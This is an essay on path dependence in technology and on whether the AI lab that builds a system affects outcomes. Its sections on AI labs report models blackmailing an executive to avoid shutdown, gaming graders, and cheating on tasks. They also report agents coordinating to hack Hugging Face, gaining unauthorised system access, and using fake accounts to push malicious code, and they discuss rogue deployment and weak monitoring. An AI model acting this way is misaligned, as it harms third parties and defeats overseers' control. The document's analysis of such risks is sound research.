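This decision could easily have been different. Three months earlier, Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993), in *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, had asked CERN's management to authorise terms that included a price list. Physicists everywhere and academics in CERN's member states would have paid nothing, and the basic server and a text-only browser would have been free under a GNU licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code. But a browser for the Macintosh would have cost 50 ECU per computer (the ECU preceded the euro). A company that used the Web internally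 would have paid 500 ECU for a single licence or 25,000 for up to 500 users. The covering memo described the terms as agreed in principle.

CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the free release to CERN's founding convention of 1953, which required the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, and suggests that CERN would make the same choice again. The convention may have helped, but it was 40 years old when the January price list won agreement in principle, so it can't have settled the matter by itself. Berners-Lee and his colleague Robert Cailliau had to change course and persuade their managers. Gopher's troubles came between the price list and the free release, and may have influenced the two men. Berners-Lee later recalled, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* (2013), that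 worried users "accosted" him in corridors at meetings that year.

Even the terms of the free release were uncertain. Berners-Lee first considered a GNU licence for all the software. According to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*, CERN feared that large computer companies would ignore the Web if its licence carried any legal risk, so it gave up its rights altogether.

Berners-Lee blamed the fees for Gopher's defeat. "Industry dropped gopher like a hot potato," he wrote in his memoir, quoted in FOLDOC's *gopher* (2001). The traffic figures suggest a slower decline. Gopher traffic grew by 997% in 1993, despite the announcement of the fees in February. Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* dates the Web's decisive lead to around the middle of 1994. The Web's share of traffic on the main American network rose from 0.002% in January 1993 to 0.25% in June, but CERN released its code late in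 that period. Mosaic, a University of Illinois browser that displayed pictures within text, appeared early in the same year, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the free release. These figures also exaggerate the Web's lead somewhat, because a single web page usually requires several files.

Lee considers the licence dispute one of several reasons the Web beat Gopher. The Web also had a better name and a more prestigious home, and its developers involved outsiders more. Lee imagines that if Gopher had won, server administrators would have maintained menus of links and repaired broken ones, while authors just posted their files. The internet would have looked more like a library catalogue, but people could still have looked things up and published.

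Who owned the system probably mattered more than where the links went. A company with legal control of the main way to publish online could have charged for it or decided who could use it. But an open system might have won even if CERN had charged, since members of the Gopher thread were already discussing a free server. CERN's choice probably had a large effect on which open system won and how soon, but a smaller effect on whether any did. The choice has lasted, since CERN could not take back the rights it had given up, and web browsers still use descendants of Berners-Lee's protocol.

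### The polio vaccines

Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a vaccine that prevented polio, but the two vaccines carried different risks. Salk killed the virus with formaldehyde and gave the vaccine by injection. The United States licensed it in April 1955. Sabin used live but weakened virus, which people could swallow, often on a lump of sugar. His vaccine was tested on millions of people in the Soviet Union in 1959. The United States licensed it in the early 1960s, and it soon replaced Salk's there.

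Salk's vaccine is dangerous if the manufacturer fails to kill all the virus, as happened at Cutter Laboratories in California in 1955. Cutter's vaccine led to about 200 cases of paralysis and ten deaths. The danger almost disappeared once the government tightened its controls. Sabin's vaccine has a risk that careful manufacturing can't remove, because the weakened virus occasionally regains its ability to cause paralysis. In the United States this happened about once for every 2.4 million doses, or eight or nine times a year. Where few people are immune, the altered virus can also spread and cause outbreaks.

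But Sabin's vaccine was cheaper, required no needles, and did more to stop the virus from spreading through the gut. These advantages made it the main tool of the worldwide campaign against polio that began in 1988, when the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year. A country with many infections and few nurses therefore had good reasons to prefer Sabin's vaccine, while a rich country without polio had little reason to accept its risk.

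Neither Salk nor Sabin was irreplaceable. Hilary Koprowski had tested a live vaccine on people in 1950, before Sabin, and Herald Cox was developing another. Without Sabin, the world would probably still have had a live vaccine, perhaps with a somewhat different risk of paralysis. Salk's killed-virus vaccine may have depended more on him, because many virologists, including Sabin, thought that only a live vaccine would give lasting protection. Yet reported cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 1,300 in 1961, before Sabin's vaccine came into wide use.

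Arthur's model would not predict lock-in here. A child gets much the same protection from Salk's killed vaccine whichever vaccine older children received, and a clinic can order a different one next year. Countries did make different choices. Sweden used only the killed vaccine and eliminated polio, and the United States returned entirely to the killed vaccine in 2000.

The United States had its last outbreak of naturally occurring polio in 1979, but over the next two decades Sabin's vaccine caused about 150 cases of paralysis there. Health officials had reasons to delay switching to a killed vaccine, including the cost of injections and the risk of imported polio, and an improved killed vaccine became available only in 1987. Still, the delay shows that a reversible design choice can last for years, and do serious harm, if an official body has to change its recommendation.

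### The QWERTY keyboard

The keyboard has the opposite pattern, since its design has lasted about 150 years but may hardly matter. Early typewriters had various layouts, many of them alphabetical. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys into the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, and the usual explanation is that he wanted to stop the type bars from jamming. Remington, a maker of guns and sewing machines, manufactured his typewriter. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines.

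Other layouts existed. In the 1890s George Blickensderfer sold a typewriter with the most common letters on the bottom row, and in the 1930s August Dvorak designed a keyboard that supporters said was much faster (Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a figure of 35%). The economic historian Paul David made QWERTY famous in a 1985 article, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, where he argued that the market had locked in an inferior standard. He gave three reasons why it persisted: keyboards and typists' skills had to match, each additional QWERTY typist made the layout cheaper for everyone else, and typists could not easily unlearn a skill. David also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which switching to Dvorak's keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

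Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had measured the two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. They preferred a 1956 test for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak's keyboard. The typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They and a group of QWERTY typists then had further training, and the QWERTY group improved more. Dvorak's supporters accused Strong of bias, but later research generally put the advantage of Dvorak's keyboard at a few per cent, far below 35%.

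Whether anyone should switch depends on how much faster the new keyboard is. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 35% faster on it, the typist recovers the lost time after about 290 hours of typing, or seven weeks of full-time work. If the gain is 5%, it takes 2,000 hours, about a year. Most keyboard users today type for only part of the day, so they would need much longer to recover the time.

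Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three kinds of dependence on the past. An early choice can persist without doing harm. It can turn out to be worse than an alternative, but only in hindsight and not by enough to justify the cost of switching. Or it can be a mistake that people could have avoided or could still profitably correct. They argued that only the last kind is a real market failure, and that economists had shown very few examples of it.

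QWERTY probably belongs to the first or second kind, so the rebuttal succeeds against David's claim that it was a costly mistake, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the layout persisted. Sholes's layout outlived the type bars and then the typewriter, and it now appears on phones, where people type with their thumbs. But it may have lasted partly because it was good enough. A layout that halved everyone's typing speed would have given employers a strong reason to pay for retraining.

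### The Wright brothers' aircraft

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered flights in December 1903. The pilot turned their aircraft by twisting its wings, and the elevator, which controlled climb and descent, was at the front. The aircraft had skids instead of wheels and took off from a rail. Within about ten years, designers had abandoned almost all of this. Glenn Curtiss and others used ailerons, which are separate hinged surfaces on the wings, and most designers moved the elevator to the tail. The monoplane Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909 had its propeller in front and looks far more like later aircraft than the Wrights' does.

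There were many alternative designs, and the Wright brothers' own design choices did not last. Their basic insight, that a pilot must be able to control roll as well as pitch and turning, still applies to aircraft today. But its survival is weak evidence of the brothers' influence, because physics would have forced any successful designer to solve the same problem of balance.

The Wrights still affected the industry through their patent, which covered the control of roll in general, including by ailerons. They sued Curtiss in 1909 and won on appeal in 1914. Lemley, whose work on simultaneous invention also covers aircraft, writes that their lawsuits delayed better aircraft by more than a decade. That seems too long, because American manufacturers agreed to share their patents in 1917, eight years after the first suit, under pressure from a government that needed aircraft for the First World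 War. Curtiss also built and sold aircraft throughout. Ron Katznelson and John Howells argue that the patents did not hold the industry back at all, and that the government wanted the sharing agreement so it could buy aircraft cheaply. American industry did lag behind Europe's by 1914, but the US Army had bought few aircraft, which could explain much of the gap. An inventor can therefore affect how fast an industry grows, at least for some years, without changing much about what it makes.

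### When an early choice lasts

A design persists most easily when people have to switch together. A typist who learned Dvorak's layout in 1940 would have had trouble finding an office that used it, and a lone website that abandoned the Web's protocol would lose its readers. Similarly, *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. An airline or a clinic can change suppliers without waiting for everyone else, so the Wrights' design and Sabin's vaccine were easier to replace. Standards are therefore often the most durable thing an inventor leaves behind, and they can outlast all the original equipment.

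The size of the installed base, meaning the equipment and skills people already have, also matters. In the earlier example, each adopter adds 2 units of value, so a lead of 50 adopters protects a technology from any rival up to 100 units better. The Wrights had sold very few aircraft when better ones appeared, and designers were improving aircraft quickly. If Curtiss had needed ten more years, launching rails already installed at many airfields might have slowed him down. Light water, by contrast, had a large installed base before its rivals were ready. Rapid improvement can therefore destroy a small lead or, if the leader learns fastest, turn it into a large one.

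Governments can give a technology an early lead by buying it before it makes commercial sense. The US Navy paid for light-water reactors when no electricity company would have, and for reasons that had little to do with generating electricity. A government can also undo an early choice if it is the main buyer, as the return to Salk's vaccine shows. Orders matter most while users have little information, because they can settle a market before buyers know what they have chosen, as they did for reactors.

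Some decisions are also hard to reverse whatever the market does. CERN could not reclaim the Web, and a power station runs for 40 years or more. The University of Minnesota could reverse its decision to charge for Gopher, though not the effect on users. It released the software under a GNU licence in September 2000, according to Wikipedia's *Gopher (protocol)*, but by then hardly anyone wanted it.

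Legal control over a design can limit its spread. Lemley describes how James Watt's broad patents drove other engineers towards different kinds of steam engine, including one that finally made steam practical for many uses. Gopher's fees also gave its users a reason to look for alternatives. Inventors who want their design to spread may do better to give it away, but they then lose the power to control what others do with it. These cases suggest that wide use can conflict with control over safety.

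The people who made the lasting choice were often not the inventors. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had proposed the water-cooled reactor for submarines, but Rickover ran the programme that bought it and made it work. CERN's managers had to approve the release of the Web, and Remington's factory spread Sholes's keyboard. In these cases, inventing something first mattered less than deploying it widely or setting the terms of its use. Frontier labs do all three, so they may have more influence than most inventors had, if their AI systems differ in design and customers or other developers build on them.

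### The missing denominator

We can't estimate from these cases how often an inventor's choices last. Writers often cite QWERTY and light-water reactors because these cases are striking, and few people write about the thousands of early designs that disappeared within a few years. Anyone judging from the famous cases would therefore overestimate how often designs lock in. The lists of multiple inventions have a similar defect, but researchers on that subject have at least tried to count whole populations of papers and patents. Nobody seems to have done this for early designs.

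The bias can also run the other way. Arthur expected the past to contain a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that might have been better with equal development. Most would be hard to recognise, because they were never developed enough to show their worth. When a lasting choice has no well-known rival, it looks like a necessity, and historians have little reason to ask who made it. If no anticlockwise clocks had survived, we might think clocks could only run in the direction they do.

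A better study would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as the 190 or so major inventions that Potter examined for parallel inventors. For each invention, researchers could record the design choices that were open at the start and check how many of the first inventor's choices were still in use 10 and 30 years later. They would have to judge which choices were really open, and this is often disputed even for a keyboard. But they would at least count choices that were abandoned, such as the Wrights' launching rail, as well as choices that lasted, such as Sholes's keyboard layout.

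## How much AI systems differ by the lab that builds them

If a careful lab and its replacement would build much the same system, it hardly matters which finishes first, because the difference in the chance of a good outcome (*g* − *r* in the formula for a lab's impact) would be close to zero. A lab can influence how its system behaves and who may use it, and it also determines who controls the system. Researchers know most about behaviour, because they can give several labs' models the same tests.

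### A shared recipe

The leading labs all build transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. They pretrain these models on much of the same public text and then train them further with reinforcement learning. They also hire from the same pool of researchers. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI.

Models trained in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to fool the grader will learn to keep doing it, whichever company runs the training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the testing group Apollo Research, describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

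Models from different labs can fail in the same way. In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic, the company best known for its concern with safety, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers built the scenario to leave few other options, so these rates don't predict how often models blackmail people in real use.

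### Documents that describe a model's character

Anthropic and OpenAI each train their models using a long published document about how the models should behave. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith mostly give reasons, hoping that Claude will hold good values of its own and use judgement where no rule applies. They set only a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules override the instructions of the business that deploys the model, and those override the user's. OpenAI also wants its models to pursue only the goals they receive through this chain.

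The contrast could matter a great deal in a transformative system. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A system with good values of its own could therefore restrain its owners, but if training gave it bad values, it might resist correction. A system that only carried out instructions would be easier to correct, but more dangerous if people with bad intentions controlled it. In practice, Anthropic's and OpenAI's aims are closer than this contrast suggests. Anthropic also ranks instructions by who gives them and wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, while OpenAI has prohibitions that no user can lift.

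A document shapes a model only as far as the training works. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI situations in which two reasonable principles conflict, and found more than 70,000 where the models' answers diverged markedly. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's models efficiency. So the lab that builds a model recognisably affects its everyday choices. Whether the lab also affects a model's willingness to deceive its developers is a separate question, and the document's wording is poor evidence about that.

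### Weights and safeguards

The clearest difference between builders is whether they release their models' weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish theirs, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep those of their best models private. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. A lab that keeps the weights private can suspend accounts or run classifiers, separate models that screen requests and block dangerous ones.

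Those safeguards work only if the company maintains them. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. For misuse by criminals, whether a model's weights are open or closed probably matters more than which of the closed labs built it. The distinction between open and closed weights matters less for loss of control, since a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before its release.

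### The same tests for several labs' models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude models best, slightly ahead of o3 |
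| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training | o3 and o4-mini generally better than Claude |
| Difficult factual questions without web access | Claude refused as many as 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming, or covertly working against instructions | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini weaker |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no seriously misaligned model in its half of the tests. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust of the models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

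The differences within each company are as striking as those between them. On scheming, the best two models came from different labs, and so did the weaker two, so knowing a model's maker would have helped little in predicting its score. VentureBeat noted that reasoning models from both labs resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. A model's standing also depends on the test, as o4-mini resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks well but did worse on Anthropic's misuse tests.

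OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions. Its testers had found some of the hostile prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then reused them on Claude, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. The models are also long out of date. But this is one of the few cases where two leading labs let each other test their models, and the results give no reason to think either lab had a large general advantage.

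METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR studied the agents that these companies used internally over one month to assess the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its knowledge or control. A June progress report (METR, 2026) shows that METR compared real incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded what the user wanted. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the study, reports 44 incidents. According to this summary, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. The agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks.

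METR reached that conclusion about the four companies' agents as a group. A joint conclusion makes sense if the companies face much the same problem, but it can also hide which one is doing worst.

### What safety ratings measure

The newest ratings of the companies themselves come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute has campaigned for slower AI development since before the index existed. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute gave the four highest-ranked companies these grades:

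| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |

*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports overall scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. According to eWeek, the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. Eighteen of the index's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, so it largely measures what a company has promised, how it is organised and how much it discloses. These may well lead to safer models, but they are only indirect evidence of how safely a model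 behaves.

Anthropic's lead is widest in governance. It has the same grade as OpenAI in risk assessment and existential safety, the two areas most relevant to whether a transformative system would go badly wrong. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are much further behind, with failing overall grades.

The value of *g* − *r* therefore depends heavily on which lab would be the replacement. Suppose a careful lab withdrew, with a 90% chance that a rival 2 points less safe would take its place and a 10% chance that one 20 points less safe would. The average difference is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points, and more than half of it comes from the less likely replacement. These numbers are invented, but they show why close results among the top three labs don't settle the question, since a small chance of a reckless winner can matter more than all the differences among the leaders.

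### Agents that attacked real targets

The most serious known failure of 2026 happened at OpenAI, when some of the many agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through METR's investigation. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the board, but over 90% of the 533 that were active on it during the attack joined in. The agents put aside their separate tasks to work together, and many took part only to help other agents. In under a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, set up their own hierarchy and reached the files they were after.

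Amodei warns against treating this incident as one company's failure. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should act as if this one had happened to it. Painter, METR's president, also discussed industry-wide patterns alongside the attack in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

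Anthropic has found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and examines them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of bad motives than OpenAI's, because Claude was attacking systems as part of a task that called for attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents had abandoned their tasks to attack something else. Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, blaming the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

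In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The configuration error doesn't explain this incident. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

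We can't rank the labs by counting such incidents, because a lab that reports fewer may have safer models or may have searched less thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It discovered the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts the search had missed to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

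### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that a lab's alignment training and safeguards were not the main reason the models of July 2026 didn't cause a catastrophe. If they had been, it would matter a great deal which lab built the models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. According to the report, the company's models are probably not very good at doing harmful things unnoticed, and they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

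Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

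On this account, which lab built a model made little difference to catastrophic risk in July, because limited ability reduces the risk from any similarly capable model, whatever its lab's values. But this protection is temporary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the July models posed low risk, this time from automating research, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Amodei similarly fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

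A transformative system will by definition have far greater abilities, so its safety will have to come from alignment and safeguards. METR's review tells us little about how labs compare on those. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but did not find that the company's training was no better than other labs'. Outsiders can't easily compare labs either. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the shortcomings of each of the company's own methods, from fixed tests to adversarial audits.

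There is some direct evidence that good intentions don't prevent mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several lapses at Anthropic, including exposing models' written reasoning to grading a good deal. Developers try to avoid this because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write what the grader likes, making the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Anthropic also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A careful lab working quickly may therefore build a less safe system than its policies imply, though we know about these lapses because Anthropic published them.

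### How safety practices spread

Labs also become more alike by copying one another. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a comparable policy after three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after seventeen. These lags are not much longer than the time labs take to match a rival's new model. Regulation probably helped, since the Future of Life Institute reports that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. But it found no published framework at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

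Outside review is spreading in the same way. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Anthropic's models, together with an independent review by METR, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Within five months METR was assessing four companies at once. Critics argued that such reviews came too late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier, and that evaluators need the same access as employees.

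In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. By mid-October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

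OpenAI adopted a weaker arrangement than Altman promised, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Assessors get access only to what each study needs. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Anthropic's version also has limits, because the company can require redactions.

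In October, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had partly limited the model's potential for misuse by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. The removal is still notable because Moonshot publishes its models' weights and can't add a safeguard later. OpenAI had similarly filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Moonshot may have copied the idea or arrived at it independently, since any company with the same worry could think of it.

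Retreats from safety commitments also spread between labs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In these cases, publishing a framework or giving evaluators access spread more easily than a promise to stop, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. But some steps that slow a company down do spread. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.

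Which part of a lab's work matters depends on how widely other labs adopt its practices. Suppose a careful lab has a 30% chance of being first to build transformative AI, and it invents a practice that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome for any lab that uses it fully. The labs are otherwise equally safe. The table compares the value of inventing the practice with that of raising the lab's chance of being first by 20 percentage points.

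| Share of the benefit that rivals obtain | Remaining difference between labs | Value of the invention | Value of the higher chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 60% | 2 points | 3.6 points | 0.4 points |
| All | 0 | 5.0 points | 0 |

When nobody copies the practice, it helps only if its inventor wins. In the middle row, it adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points through the inventor and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points through the rivals. The more completely a practice spreads, the more its inventor matters and the less it matters which lab finally builds transformative AI. How strongly the table supports staying in the race also depends on whether a lab has to be at the frontier for others to copy it.

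Inventors of safety practices can be replaced too. If another group would have introduced the same practice a year later, the original inventor adds only one year of its use. That extra year affects the outcome only if transformative AI arrives during it or if the early version becomes the standard. The inventor also does not have to be a company that builds frontier models. METR, a nonprofit, helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to a model's capabilities before any lab adopted it.

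### Who controls the labs

Who controls a lab would matter even if every lab's system behaved identically. If a system faithfully follows its developer's instructions, whoever can direct the developer also controls the system. Success at alignment therefore makes ownership more important, and a transformative system controlled by a few unaccountable people could be a bad outcome in itself.

The labs are governed quite differently on paper. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent, and in October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board. After a restructuring in October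 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta.

Formal powers can fail or go unused. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report, according to Mowshowitz's discussion of that report. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling its internal safety group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the wishes of senior executives. Anthropic's higher grade for governance may thus reflect a real difference, but nobody has seen whether its arrangements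 would hold if a decision would deprive shareholders of a transformative system.

Governments can override all of these arrangements. Between 2024 and 2026, by the institute's account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic has kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Amodei counts its clash with the US Department of War among the choices that hurt the company most. A government might take control of a lab it thought was close to a decisive technology. If so, the winning lab's country could matter more than which company it is. A careful American lab that beat a less careful American rival might hand its system to the same officials the rival would have.

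## What race models say about adding or removing a careful lab

How safely a lab builds AI depends partly on how close its rivals are. A lab that joins the race can therefore make the others less safe, even if computing power sets the date transformative AI arrives. Economists and philosophers have studied this effect with race models, in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

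### The leader's margin

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so

> score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety is then the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety makes no difference.

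Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. That gives the second team almost a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, but it can stop at 0.2, because the second team would then need a safety below zero to win.

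With lower enmity, the second team gives up sooner. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth *s* minus the margin to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The second team holds back when the latter is at least as large, so

> highest safety the leader can afford = margin ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the example would let the leader double its safety to 0.4.

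The number of teams matters because a larger field tends to be more crowded at the top. If *n* capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The average margin between the top two is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and at full enmity the chance of disaster is *n*/(*n* + 1). The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives the same result. Disaster is less likely if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own:

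| Teams | Average margin | Disaster, capabilities known to all | Disaster, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 80% |

These risks are so high partly because skill matters little in this example. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 5 instead, the chance of disaster with three informed teams would be 26%.

More teams generally make disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

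*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that knowing more about rivals isn't always harmful. Competitors may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but they may cut corners if they learn that they are close.

### Adding one lab to the model

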